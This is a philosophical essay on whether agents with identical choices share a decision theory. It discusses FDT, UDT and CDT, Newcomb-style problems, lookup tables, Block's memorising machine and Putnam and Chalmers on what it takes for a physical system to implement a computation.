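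The revised agent initially ignores its number and compares all four ways of assigning an act to each number. "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" each earn $10 per copy, and the other two earn nothing. Both copies break the tie the same way, say in favour of the first, and then each looks up the act for its own number.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. Let f be a mapping from every possible input to an output, and let E be a way in which the programs the agent cares about might run. M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. Then

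EU(f) = the sum, over every E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the mapping f\* with the highest EU and, when it receives X, returns f\*(X).

The formula ranks mappings and has no term for the steps an agent takes to compute one. Two programs that implement the same f therefore get the same score, as long as M depends only on f. This would no longer be true in a world where each second of running time lowered a program's score.

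The numbered copies are also a problem for the exception for ties. Suppose copy 1 breaks the tie in favour of "A for 1, B for 2", while a second agent, in the place of copy 2, breaks it in favour of "B for 1, A for 2". Both follow McAllister's rule, but both choose A and get nothing. So an agent that relies on another to choose as it does may need the other to break ties the same way, as well as to share its criterion.

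Not everyone accepts that an agent should evaluate whole mappings from inputs to acts. In MacAskill's counterexample, an agent sees a bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the empty right box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would go right. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because an agent disposed to go left will almost never find a bomb there. The MIRI researcher Abram Demski replied that UDT judges a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything, and that by those probabilities, going left is best. Even if MacAskill is right, his example doesn't refute the choices view, because an agent that evaluates one act at a time still has a mapping that we can compare with another agent's.

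### Why "functional" and not "algorithmic"

The name of FDT provides a little more evidence. In an online discussion, somebody asked how an FDT agent should treat an opponent that runs a completely different algorithm but very probably gives the same output. A participant in MIRI's discussions of the name replied that this was why they had suggested "functional decision theory" rather than "algorithmic decision theory". They said the details of the opponent's algorithm don't matter if its functional behaviour already settles how it will respond.

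That was one person's reason for suggesting a name, and the theory's authors went on using both words. Other people at MIRI describe the theory differently. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Scott Garrabrant says that the heart of FDT is to think "I am an algorithm" instead of "I am a physical object". Demski says that an agent can't change its whole algorithm, so it makes little sense to evaluate different ones. He says the agent controls its policy, which is roughly the mapping from inputs to outputs that its algorithm implements. The two remarks are compatible, because Garrabrant is contrasting algorithms with physical objects, not with functions. Demski's is closer to the choices view, although he is talking about what an agent controls and not about when two agents share a theory.

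### Timing, heat and other outputs

So far an output has meant an act such as taking one box, but a machine also affects its surroundings in other ways. Pruss (2021), in *Functionalism and multiple realizability*, considers two computers that sort names alphabetically, one with quicksort and the other with bubble sort. They return the same list, but the quicksort machine usually finishes sooner and heats up less. In a game where timing matters, the moment of the answer is itself an output, and heat is a kind of output too. Pruss suggests that we ignore both because they mean nothing to the people who designed or use the computers. An evolved brain has no designer or user, so it is much harder to say what its outputs are.

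If every physical effect counted as an output, the choices view would be stricter than a view that requires the same algorithm. The same program on two laptops would have two decision theories if one laptop ran hotter. A defender will probably say that the decision problem specifies which effects count as outputs. In Newcomb's problem the options are taking one box and taking both, so warming the room doesn't count. If agents were paid only for answers given within a second, "one box within a second" and "one box later" would be different acts.

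This reply creates a difficulty because the view requires agreement in *every* problem, including those with deadlines. If two networks compute the same function at different speeds, one will meet some deadline that the other misses. The best solution may be to distinguish what an agent selects from the side effects of selecting it. For example, a ten-second delay is a choice if the agent decided to wait, but a side effect if the agent spent that time deciding. CDT, EDT and FDT rank only the first kind of delay. The distinction is sensible, but the two delays can look the same from outside, so applying it may require knowing how the agent works.

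Whether a problem is fair depends on the same distinction. A prize for the machine that runs coolest is fair if producing heat is something the machine does, but not if the heat is a side effect.

A similar question is what counts as an input. If the standard sums of money, M and K, are fixed and p is the only input, the threshold network computes the same function as the summing network, but not if M and K are also inputs. Requiring agreement on all possible inputs favours treating M and K as inputs, since the sums could have been different. But the same reasoning would make almost any fixed fact about an agent's situation an input, so a defender of the view needs a way to decide which facts count.

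### A game that punishes acting like Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and give an example that shows why. Suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win.

Taken literally, their definition makes this game fair. Suppose the options are left and right, and the copy goes left. Everyone who goes left loses and everyone who goes right wins, so the outcome depends only on what the player does. But Fiona can't exploit this, because if she went right, the copy would too. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as unfair to her, and would compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

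The game is a weaker objection to the choices view than one might expect. Let Greta be an agent who makes all of Fiona's choices but runs on entirely different code. Greta loses the game too, because losing depends on the function an agent computes and not on the algorithm that computes it. Fiona and Greta would also receive the same amount from a mind reader who pays only those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Agents that always choose alike therefore do equally well in some unfair problems as well as in all the fair ones.

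The claim that FDT does best in fair problems is harder to defend. MacAskill calls it a weak argument as long as nobody can define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. The definition could require that each act would lead to the same outcome whoever performed it. The game is then unfair, because Carl would win by going right and Fiona would not. But it is unclear whether Greta would win by going right. If the copy's choice depends on the function that she and Fiona share, the copy would go right too, and Greta would lose. She would win if the copy's choice depends only on Fiona's algorithm, because the copy would still go left.

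So we must decide whether Greta has Fiona's decision function before we can apply the repaired definition to her, and a defender who used the definition to show that she does would be arguing in a circle. The simpler argument from equal earnings is not circular, because it compares only what the two agents actually receive, and both agents lose.

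## The view that the same computation is required

Greta makes all the same choices as Fiona, but one could still deny that they have the same decision theory. On this view, a decision theory is a way of arriving at choices, so two agents share one only if they arrive at their choices in the same way, at some level of detail.

### Three ways to imagine an act

Yudkowsky and Soares give this view considerable support. They say that an agent weighs an act by constructing a "hypothetical", a temporary picture of how things would be if it took that act. EDT agents construct one by treating the act as evidence, CDT agents by changing the act itself, and FDT agents by changing the output of their decision function. Two agents can therefore agree about the actual world and want the same things, yet construct different hypotheticals.

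An observer who looks only at an agent's choices can mistake the agent's hypotheticals for its beliefs. Suppose Carl meets Death in Damascus, and someone offers him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide whether he stays or flees to Aleppo, he has a 50% chance of keeping a life he values at $1,000,000. Carl knows that Death will find him without the coin, but he turns it down. As a CDT agent, he compares the two cities while holding Death's location fixed, and on that comparison one of them always offers at least even odds of survival. An observer who inferred Carl's beliefs from his refusal would conclude that he expected a fair chance of surviving without the coin. The choices view counts beliefs among an agent's inputs, so to apply it correctly, the observer has to know how Carl gets from beliefs to choices.

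### Two refusals

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which Carl and Fiona make the same choice for different reasons. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if she got a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two".

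An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has come, paying would prove that the house has no termites, while refusing would prove that it has them.

Carl refuses because paying doesn't get rid of termites. If he thinks the probability of termites is p, he expects to lose $1,000,000p by refusing and $1,000 more by paying.

Fiona considers what her decision function returns when the letter comes. Let t be the probability of termites before anyone sends a letter. If the function returns "pay", the letter comes only if the house has no termites, and her expected loss is $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t). If it returns "refuse", the letter comes only if the house has termites, she never pays, and her expected loss is $1,000,000t. With t = 0.1, those losses are $100,900 and $100,000, so she refuses too.

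Carl and Fiona must both have termites, since they got the letter and refused. If we ask what would have happened if they had paid, they answer differently:

| | Letter comes | Termites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to both | yes | yes | $1,000,000 |
| Carl, on what would have happened | yes | yes | $1,001,000 |
| Fiona, on what would have happened | no | yes | $1,000,000 |

Carl's answer implies that the predictor made a mistake, although he accepts that she never does. In Fiona's answer, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, so paying would have cost Fiona nothing in this case. She refuses because of the other case, where the house is clean and an agent who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000.

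Carl and Fiona both refuse in XOR blackmail, but they choose differently in Newcomb's problem and in mechanical blackmail, so they are not an example of two agents with the same choices and different theories. Still, we can learn something from their answers that we can't learn from their refusals. Carl holds the prediction fixed when he imagines a different act, so we can expect him to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fiona lets the prediction change, so we can expect her to take one.

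Two agents can also make the same choices but give different answers to "what if" questions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even perfect performance on a large family of goals does not, in general, determine what an agent would say about two acts on the same occasion. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each lights a lamp half the time. In one version, a single hidden coin decides for both buttons, so if one lights the lamp, the other would have too. In another version, the buttons always do opposite things, so if one lights the lamp, the other would not have. Both buttons are equally good in both versions, so an agent who wants light has no reason to choose differently. Agents who disagree about what the other button would have done have different beliefs about the machine, not different decision theories, but the example shows that an agent's choices need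 not reveal what it thinks would have happened if it had chosen differently.

### A machine with every answer stored

The best-known argument that process matters even when behaviour matches perfectly is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any conversation of up to an hour. A large team of programmers lists every string of sentences that someone could type in that time, and keeps the strings in which one party's contributions all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds a string that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. It responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because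 its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. One objection is that he is just redefining "intelligent". He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn how Jones does it, we stop thinking he is a genius, without changing the meaning of the word.

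Block's view of intelligence rules out at least one kind of process but doesn't require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says that it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Nobody could build the machine Block describes. He considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses physics to assess such machines, and his *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises the result. Given how much information space-time can store and transmit, he concludes, a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for no more than a few seconds. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what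 intelligence is. Someone asking what it is to have a decision theory can give the same answer. Shieber's result matters more to someone who wants to know what real systems with matching behaviour are likely to have in common.

### A record of Fiona's choices

Suppose Fiona works through a long but finite list of decision problems, each of which specifies her beliefs, her graph and her observations, and somebody writes down her choices. A machine that looks up these choices will agree with FDT on every problem in the list. It will refuse both blackmailers and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

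The programmers can also store Fiona's answer about what would have happened if she had paid, so we can't expose the machine by asking it that question. But they haven't reproduced the connection between her answer and her choice. Fiona refuses because of what she finds when she imagines paying, so she would pay if a surgeon altered what she imagines to make paying look better. The machine would still refuse if a programmer altered its stored answer about paying, because its choice is a separate entry.

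This is a good reason to say that the machine only records FDT. Fiona used the theory to fill in the table, and nothing uses it now. (A table that matched her choices by accident would have even less claim to the theory.)

However, intelligence may be a poor guide to what having a decision theory requires. Jones is no genius, but he does play chess brilliantly. If having a decision theory is like being a genius, it matters where the choices come from and the machine doesn't have FDT, but if it is like playing good chess, the machine has FDT, at least for the problems in the list. The machine meets FDT's criterion for judging acts without using its procedure for choosing them, so whether it has FDT depends on which of the two is required.

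### From choices to structure

Making the same choices might be good evidence of using the same process, even if it doesn't guarantee it. *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent probably has an agent's internal structure, and traces the conjecture within this field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes that this structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible acts, and a representation of values that selects among the results. Suppose we run many policies in a wide range of environments and discard those that perform badly. The hope is to prove that the better the remaining policies perform, and the longer they have run, the more of this structure they must have. Nobody has yet stated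 the conjecture precisely enough to prove, and *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page last edited in March 2026, still describes it as a question.

Lookup tables are an obvious obstacle, because any policy that performs well could have a table version that performs equally well. One remedy is to add environments until an observation comes up that the table has no entry for. Another is to limit the length of the program, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are more than a billion possible sequences after 30 steps.

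*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how long a table has to be. Suppose a table stores a codeword for every input and every output, T codewords in all, and codeword i appears nᵢ times. To save space, the most common codewords should be the shortest, and the best length for codeword i is log₂(T/nᵢ) bits. The table therefore needs at least

the sum, over every distinct codeword i, of nᵢ × log₂(T/nᵢ) bits.

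If a program is shorter than this and still gives the right output for every input, it can't be a table of this kind.

The table network from the first section has 101,000 rows, so T is 202,000. Each input appears once, while "one box" appears 25,450 times and "both boxes" appears 75,550 times. The formula gives about 1.96 million bits, or 245 kilobytes, but the inequality that the table reproduces fits on one line of code.

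The result depends on what counts as a table. If the 101,000 cases come in a fixed order, a program can leave out the inputs and store one bit per answer, which takes only 101,000 bits. One reader of the post raised a related worry about programs that first convert the input into a shorter code and then look up the code. Ruling out a table also doesn't show which other process is there, since the summing and ratio networks could both be very short.

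There are theorems about one part of the structure, the model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to work out the agent's environment from its choices between either-or goals. In Nayebi's version of the method, the agent commits itself at the start to one of two outcomes: an action will produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or it will do so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches shows roughly how likely the result is. If the true probability is P, the estimate of Richens and colleagues is wrong by at most

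√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

That is about 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101. No such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results.

So a capable agent's choices contain a model of its world. But the method uses only the choices, so it would recover the same model from a lookup table that produced them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use". Their environments also contain no predictors, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the act. CDT, EDT and FDT therefore recommend the same acts, and an agent could succeed with any of them.

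Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, and Nayebi covers agents that perform well only on average and don't observe everything. Nayebi also shows that two nearly optimal agents must distinguish the same situations, up to a relabelling, if neither stores more than it needs. This result comes closer to showing that the same behaviour implies the same process, but two agents could draw the same distinctions and still use them in different calculations.

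### Why it helps to know the process

Knowing how an agent chooses helps predict its choices in untested cases. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes two hypothetical AIs that perform equally well in training, although one computes the best strategy and the other looks it up in a table. They may behave very differently outside the training environment. Similarly, the table network has no answer for p = 0.705.

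Process also matters if something damages the agent. At the standard sums with p = 0.6, the summing network and the ratio network both take one box. Suppose an accident halves the signal for pM in the summing network and the signal for 2p − 1 in the ratio network. The summing network now compares 300,000 with 401,000 and takes both boxes, while the ratio network compares 0.1 with 0.001 and still takes one. In the table network, damage to a single row would change only one answer.

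Retraining could separate them too. Suppose the predictor retires, and a coin toss now decides whether to fill the opaque box, so that taking both boxes is always best. Fiona only has to delete the arrow from her decision function to the contents of the box. The table network needs 25,450 new entries, one for each case in which it used to take one box. (These are invented examples, and what happens in trained networks is an empirical question.)

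Finally, the process can indicate which decision theory an agent would want to have. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering Carl two binding commitments, one made before the prediction to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and another not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He would eagerly accept the first and reject the second. If he could rewrite himself, he would stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem that had already begun. Fiona would not want to switch to CDT even after receiving a blackmail letter. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT recommends its own use in all fair problems. A table of Fiona's choices would record this preference only if it included her choice about whether to switch.

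### Evidence or essence

A defender of the choices view can accept nearly all of this. Untested inputs and offers to rewrite one's own code are further decision problems, and the choices view already requires agreement on every such problem. On this view, we look inside an agent to find out how it would choose, so its process is evidence of its decision theory rather than part of it. In the discussion below *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, its author concedes that there would not be much of an interesting difference between two programs that matched on every conceivable input.

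Damage is a better example for the process view, because an injury isn't a decision problem. The summing and ratio networks could give the same output for every input and still behave differently once damaged. But that is an odd reason to say they have different theories now, since two people can share the same politics even if a stroke would change the politics of only one of them.

Another objection is that people follow decision theories without computing them. Suppose a woman thought through mechanical blackmail years ago and has refused all blackmailers out of habit ever since. When a letter arrives, she constructs no hypotheticals and just gives her stored response, like a lookup table with one row.

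The process view could require less. Yudkowsky and Soares let an FDT agent use any method to work out what depends on her decision. They require only that when she imagines a different act, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on her decision procedure's output, and in nothing else. People can roughly do this without equations. But the ratio network doesn't imagine anything, so it would fail even this requirement, and it seems too strict to deny that it has the theory just because its designer did some algebra in advance.

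Block's treatment of the Martians suggests a still weaker requirement, which excludes only bare tables. The ratio network would then qualify, and so would Greta, unless her code is just a list of Fiona's answers. This requirement is more plausible, but it hardly demands the *same* computation any more, since it amounts to the choices view with an exception for tables.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the search for an inner process. It argues that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from interaction with an environment without any explicit representation of a goal. If the same is true of decision theories, Greta could have Fiona's theory even if nobody could find anything like Fiona's hypotheticals inside her.

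### Thinking of oneself as an algorithm

One possible argument for identifying agents with their algorithms is that FDT agents do well. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, twins who each think "I am this algorithm" cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while CDT twins get $1,000 each.

But this kind of success is too easy to achieve. A "genetic decision theory" could tell an agent to identify with its genes and to choose as if for everyone who shares them. Identical twins who followed it would also cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, but we wouldn't conclude from this that agents are genomes. The twins cooperate because each assumes from the start that the other is, in effect, the same agent. A CDT agent doesn't assume this, so it is arguable that it faces a different decision problem and that comparing their winnings doesn't show who reasons better. This objection implies that we should settle what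 an agent is before comparing decision theories.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that much of the disagreement with academic decision theorists comes from different ideas of what decision theory is for.

The argument for identifying with an algorithm is better than the one for identifying with a genome. If a follower of genetic decision theory meets an identical twin who follows CDT, the twin will defect and take $1,001,000, leaving the follower with nothing. Sharing an algorithm, unlike sharing genes, ensures that two people will choose alike, provided that they have the same input and neither makes a mistake. This argument relies on accurate prediction, so the same objection doesn't apply to it. But it gives little support to the view that the steps themselves matter. Shared steps are useful here only because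 they ensure shared choices, and two programs that compute the same function by different steps will choose alike just as reliably.

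## The view that nothing settles whether two systems run the same algorithm

Whether Greta has Fiona's decision theory depends on which function Greta's code computes, according to the choices view, or on which steps it takes, according to the process view. Both views assume there are facts about which function a system computes and which steps it takes. William MacAskill denies this, or at least thinks the facts depend on how someone chooses to interpret the machine. If he is right, an FDT agent can't find out which other systems share its decision function, because there is no fact about which ones do.

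### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins with an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign calculator is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If instead they use a minus sign to mark positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes, and that no deeper fact makes either description right. In general, he says, a process runs no particular algorithm until somebody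 interprets its inputs and outputs.

He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent. On one reading of the simulation's outputs, it runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one-boxing. On another, it runs a different algorithm, and FDT recommends two-boxing. Since the choice of reading is arbitrary, FDT's recommendation is indeterminate even when the simulation is perfect.

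One could object that the foreigners may settle which algorithm the calculator runs by what they mean by a minus sign, even though the inside of the calculator doesn't settle it. This reply won't help with a simulation that has no users, or whose users never look at its outputs.

There is a larger gap in the step from "a different algorithm" to "two-box". A machine that adds and then reverses the sign still has to add. On either reading, what the foreign calculator shows depends on what 6288 + 1048 comes to, and if the sum were 3159, it would show −3159. In the same way, a simulation that we read as giving the opposite of the agent's choice would still give a different output if the agent's decision function did. Nor does a new reading change what the predictor puts in the box. So the prediction depends on the agent's decision function on both readings, and FDT recommends one-boxing on both.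 (*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also treats such differences as harmless, by relabelling the outputs.)

MacAskill anticipates part of this reply, saying in passing that he expects the same trouble for any account of when one algorithm's output depends on another's. But his calculator example doesn't show this, because the dependence is the same on both of his readings. To show it, he would need stranger readings, which pair a machine's states with an algorithm's states in whatever way makes them match.

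### What a rock computes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that readings of this kind are always available. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the argument and answers it. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Its states in the seven successive minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If "a" means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" means being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any machine with a finite number of states and no inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements all such machines.

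Chalmers objects that this pairing only records what the rock happened to do. An object implements a machine only if it also *would* have moved to the right next state from other states. In slightly different surroundings, the rock might have gone from s₁ to something quite unlike s₂. And nothing in the rock corresponds to the states that the machine could have entered but didn't.

Chalmers then shows that this requirement is too weak. An object can meet it for every machine without inputs if it contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Machines with inputs and outputs are harder to imitate, and Putnam claimed only that an object implements every such machine whose outputs match its own for each input. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every number with one that checks whether the number is prime and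 then outputs zero either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its past inputs, it counts as implementing the second. By this standard, if two systems compute the same function, they almost automatically run the same algorithms, and the process view adds nothing to the choices view.

Chalmers's solution is to describe a machine's state as a list of separate parts. An object implements the machine only if each part corresponds to a different region of the object, and the regions affect one another as the machine's rules require. An object could fake this only if every region kept a record of all the others. An object with three parts would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No real object could grow this way, but Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible and that his definition would wrongly count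 it as implementing the machine. He also worries that the definition may exclude some real computers, because they move the same piece of data from one region of memory to another.

Philosophers have not agreed on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a recent proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) that a physical state must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. A rock warming in the sun fails this test because its temperature reveals how far the sequence has got, which a "0" or "1" alone does not. Others require a computer's parts to have the function of computing, which also rules out rocks. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* rejects Chalmers's appeal to what an object would have done, but does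 not try to defend Putnam's conclusion about every object and every machine.

This dispute is mostly about minds, and it may be odd for a person's experiences to depend on what her brain would have done in circumstances that never arose. The requirement is much more natural in FDT, where a rock that matches one run of a function by luck no more computes that function than the jammed calculator does.

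Chalmers's definition doesn't settle MacAskill's original example, however. It pairs a system's physical inputs and outputs with the machine's, and Chalmers notes that some pairings should be ruled out but doesn't specify which. If reversing a sign is allowed, each calculator implements both addition and addition followed by a change of sign, so they have two algorithms in common. If it isn't allowed, they may have neither in common. Whether a system implements a machine is objective for any given pairing, but someone still has to specify which pairings are allowed.

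### A stray copy in the economy

MacAskill agrees that the best reply to him would be a good account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, but he worries that on almost all such accounts, one process can run many algorithms at once. Suppose some part of the US economy matched FDT's algorithm. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent imagines that its algorithm returns "two boxes". It would then also have to imagine a different economy, and the gains or losses there might outweigh anything in the boxes. MacAskill thinks the economy is obviously irrelevant to the choice.

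On Chalmers's account, such a match would be an astonishing coincidence. Parts of the economy would have to correspond to parts of the agent's computation, including in how they would respond to inputs they never received. But supporters of FDT can't dismiss the match just because it is a coincidence. The calculator on the far side of the universe has no common origin with ours either, and Yudkowsky and Soares still want its display to depend on the same sum. Supporters could therefore accept that if part of the economy computed the agent's decision function, reliably and for every input, the agent should take that into account.

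Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, calls stray processes one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. Like MacAskill, he thinks an account fails if it includes them, but he treats this as a test for future accounts rather than a reason to give up. He doesn't offer an account that passes the test.

### Three ways to find a common divisor

Even if everyone agreed about which program each machine runs, it could still be unclear when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore listed this among the problems of logic for the new century, and asked for a precise definition under which some programs for a function express the same algorithm and others express different ones. He called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky", and Blass and colleagues argue that he was right. They consider only programs that run one small step at a time, without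 randomness or outside help, because a definition that fails for these can't work for programs in general.

Their main example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. A third version divides, but instead of the remainder it uses the distance to the *nearest* multiple, above or below. Applied to 12 and 44, the three versions go as follows:

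| Version | Numbers calculated on the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 8, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Subtraction | 32, 20, 8, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Nearest multiple | 4, 0 | 4 |

There are good reasons to call the first two different algorithms. Subtraction takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can still do it. But most mathematicians call both of them "the Euclidean algorithm", and when asked what that is, they usually describe the division version, which isn't the one Euclid gave. The level of description also matters. On a very simple computer that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions may turn into the same program.

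Whether two programs run the same algorithm can also depend on one's purpose. Suppose one program needs the output of another as its input. We could run the second program once and store its output, which is fast but may need a lot of memory. Or we could rerun it from the beginning whenever the first program needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. Blass and colleagues suggest that these may be two algorithms for someone programming a small device, while the difference may be a detail for someone with time and memory to spare. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from whole numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it, not its speed.

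### Chains of small changes

The difficulty remains even when the person and the purpose are fixed. Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting the papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack contains one paper and insertion sort if a single stack contains them all, and most people would call those different algorithms. But allowing one more paper in each stack hardly seems to create a new algorithm. Sameness is supposed to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. So if none of the small changes makes a difference, mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

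Another of their chains ends in a lookup table. The first program asks up to six yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines what it asks next. Across all possible runs, it might ask 63 different questions. The last program looks up the answers to all 63 at once and finds its output in a table with an entry for every possible combination of answers, or 2⁶³ entries (about nine quintillion). The programs in between look up the first *k* answers in a table and then ask the remaining questions one by one. Going from *k* to *k* + 1 looks like minor bookkeeping, but repeating that change turns a step-by-step procedure into an enormous table. The weakest version of the process view, which excludes only bare tables, therefore has no sharp boundary between what it excludes and what it allows.

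Blass and colleagues appeal to what competent people would say about particular programs, and conclude that no precise relation fits all of those judgements. This argument is not an impossibility theorem like the one about checking whether two programs compute the same function. Precise relations do exist, and one of them counts two programs as the same only if they have the same possible states, starting states, and next step from each state. It separates all three versions of Euclid's algorithm, so it draws more distinctions than people ordinarily do. A defender of the process view could stipulate this relation or a looser one, but would then have to explain why an agent's choices should depend on that relation rather than a similar one.

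It also doesn't follow that there is never a fact about whether two programs express the same algorithm. Some people are plainly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. Similarly, two copies of one program plainly run the same algorithm, and a program that adds numbers runs a different algorithm from one that sorts names. Blass and colleagues describe clear cases on each side and a gray area in between when they discuss the similar question of when two proofs are the same. MacAskill's claim that there is never a fact without an interpretation is much stronger than theirs, and their examples don't support it.

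These examples pose almost no problem for the choices view. Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, two programs either agree on every input or they don't. All three versions of Euclid's algorithm compute the same function. The programs in the chain from mergesort to insertion sort also compute the same function as each other. If neighbours in a chain always compute the same function, the two ends do too, so no paradox arises. But someone still has to decide what counts as an input or output, both for MacAskill's calculators and for timing and heat.

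### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill separately argues that there is no sharp line between mere statistical regularities, which FDT agents ignore, and predictions, which they take into account. Suppose a physical condition S, such as a brain lesion, tends to make people one-box and also tends to cause money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S works through another agent, who looks for S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the person one-box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that the recommendation should change just because the influence passes through an agent. It is also unclear what FDT would recommend if the agent barely understood what she was doing.

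FDT may not give the answer he expects. If she only checks for the lesion, she is like the predictor who looks at eye colour, and under FDT the agent should still take both boxes. A commenter who works at MIRI makes much the same point. FDT's advice should change only if she works out what the agent will decide, using S as part of the evidence.

MacAskill's second sequence avoids this reply. He imagines S itself becoming gradually more complicated until it is a predictor making predictions. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny change in S's physical make-up could reverse what a rational person should do.

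Demski and the MIRI commenter answer that choices often switch at thresholds. If one hotel's price slowly rises past another's, at some point a guest should change hotels. Demski adds that CDT has such thresholds too. If a coin flip determines which of two causal structures an agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse CDT's recommendation.

How good this answer is depends on whether the dependence between the agent and S grows gradually. Suppose that with probability s the content of the opaque box follows the agent's decision function perfectly, and that otherwise it is independent of that function. With M and K as before, one-boxing is then worth sM − K more than two-boxing. At the standard sums, the advice switches at s = 0.001, but one-boxing is only $100 worse at s = 0.0009 and only $100 better at s = 0.0011. As with the hotels, the advice changes abruptly while the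 values change smoothly, so an agent that misjudges s slightly doesn't lose much.

If S either depends on the decision function or doesn't, with nothing in between, the values jump as well. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the line, and with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after it. Nothing like this happens with the hotels. Demski also points out, correctly, that a small physical change can make a large difference to what causes what, but an experimenter can usually detect such a change by intervening. The closest equivalent for FDT is to give the agent new source code and see whether the prediction changes.

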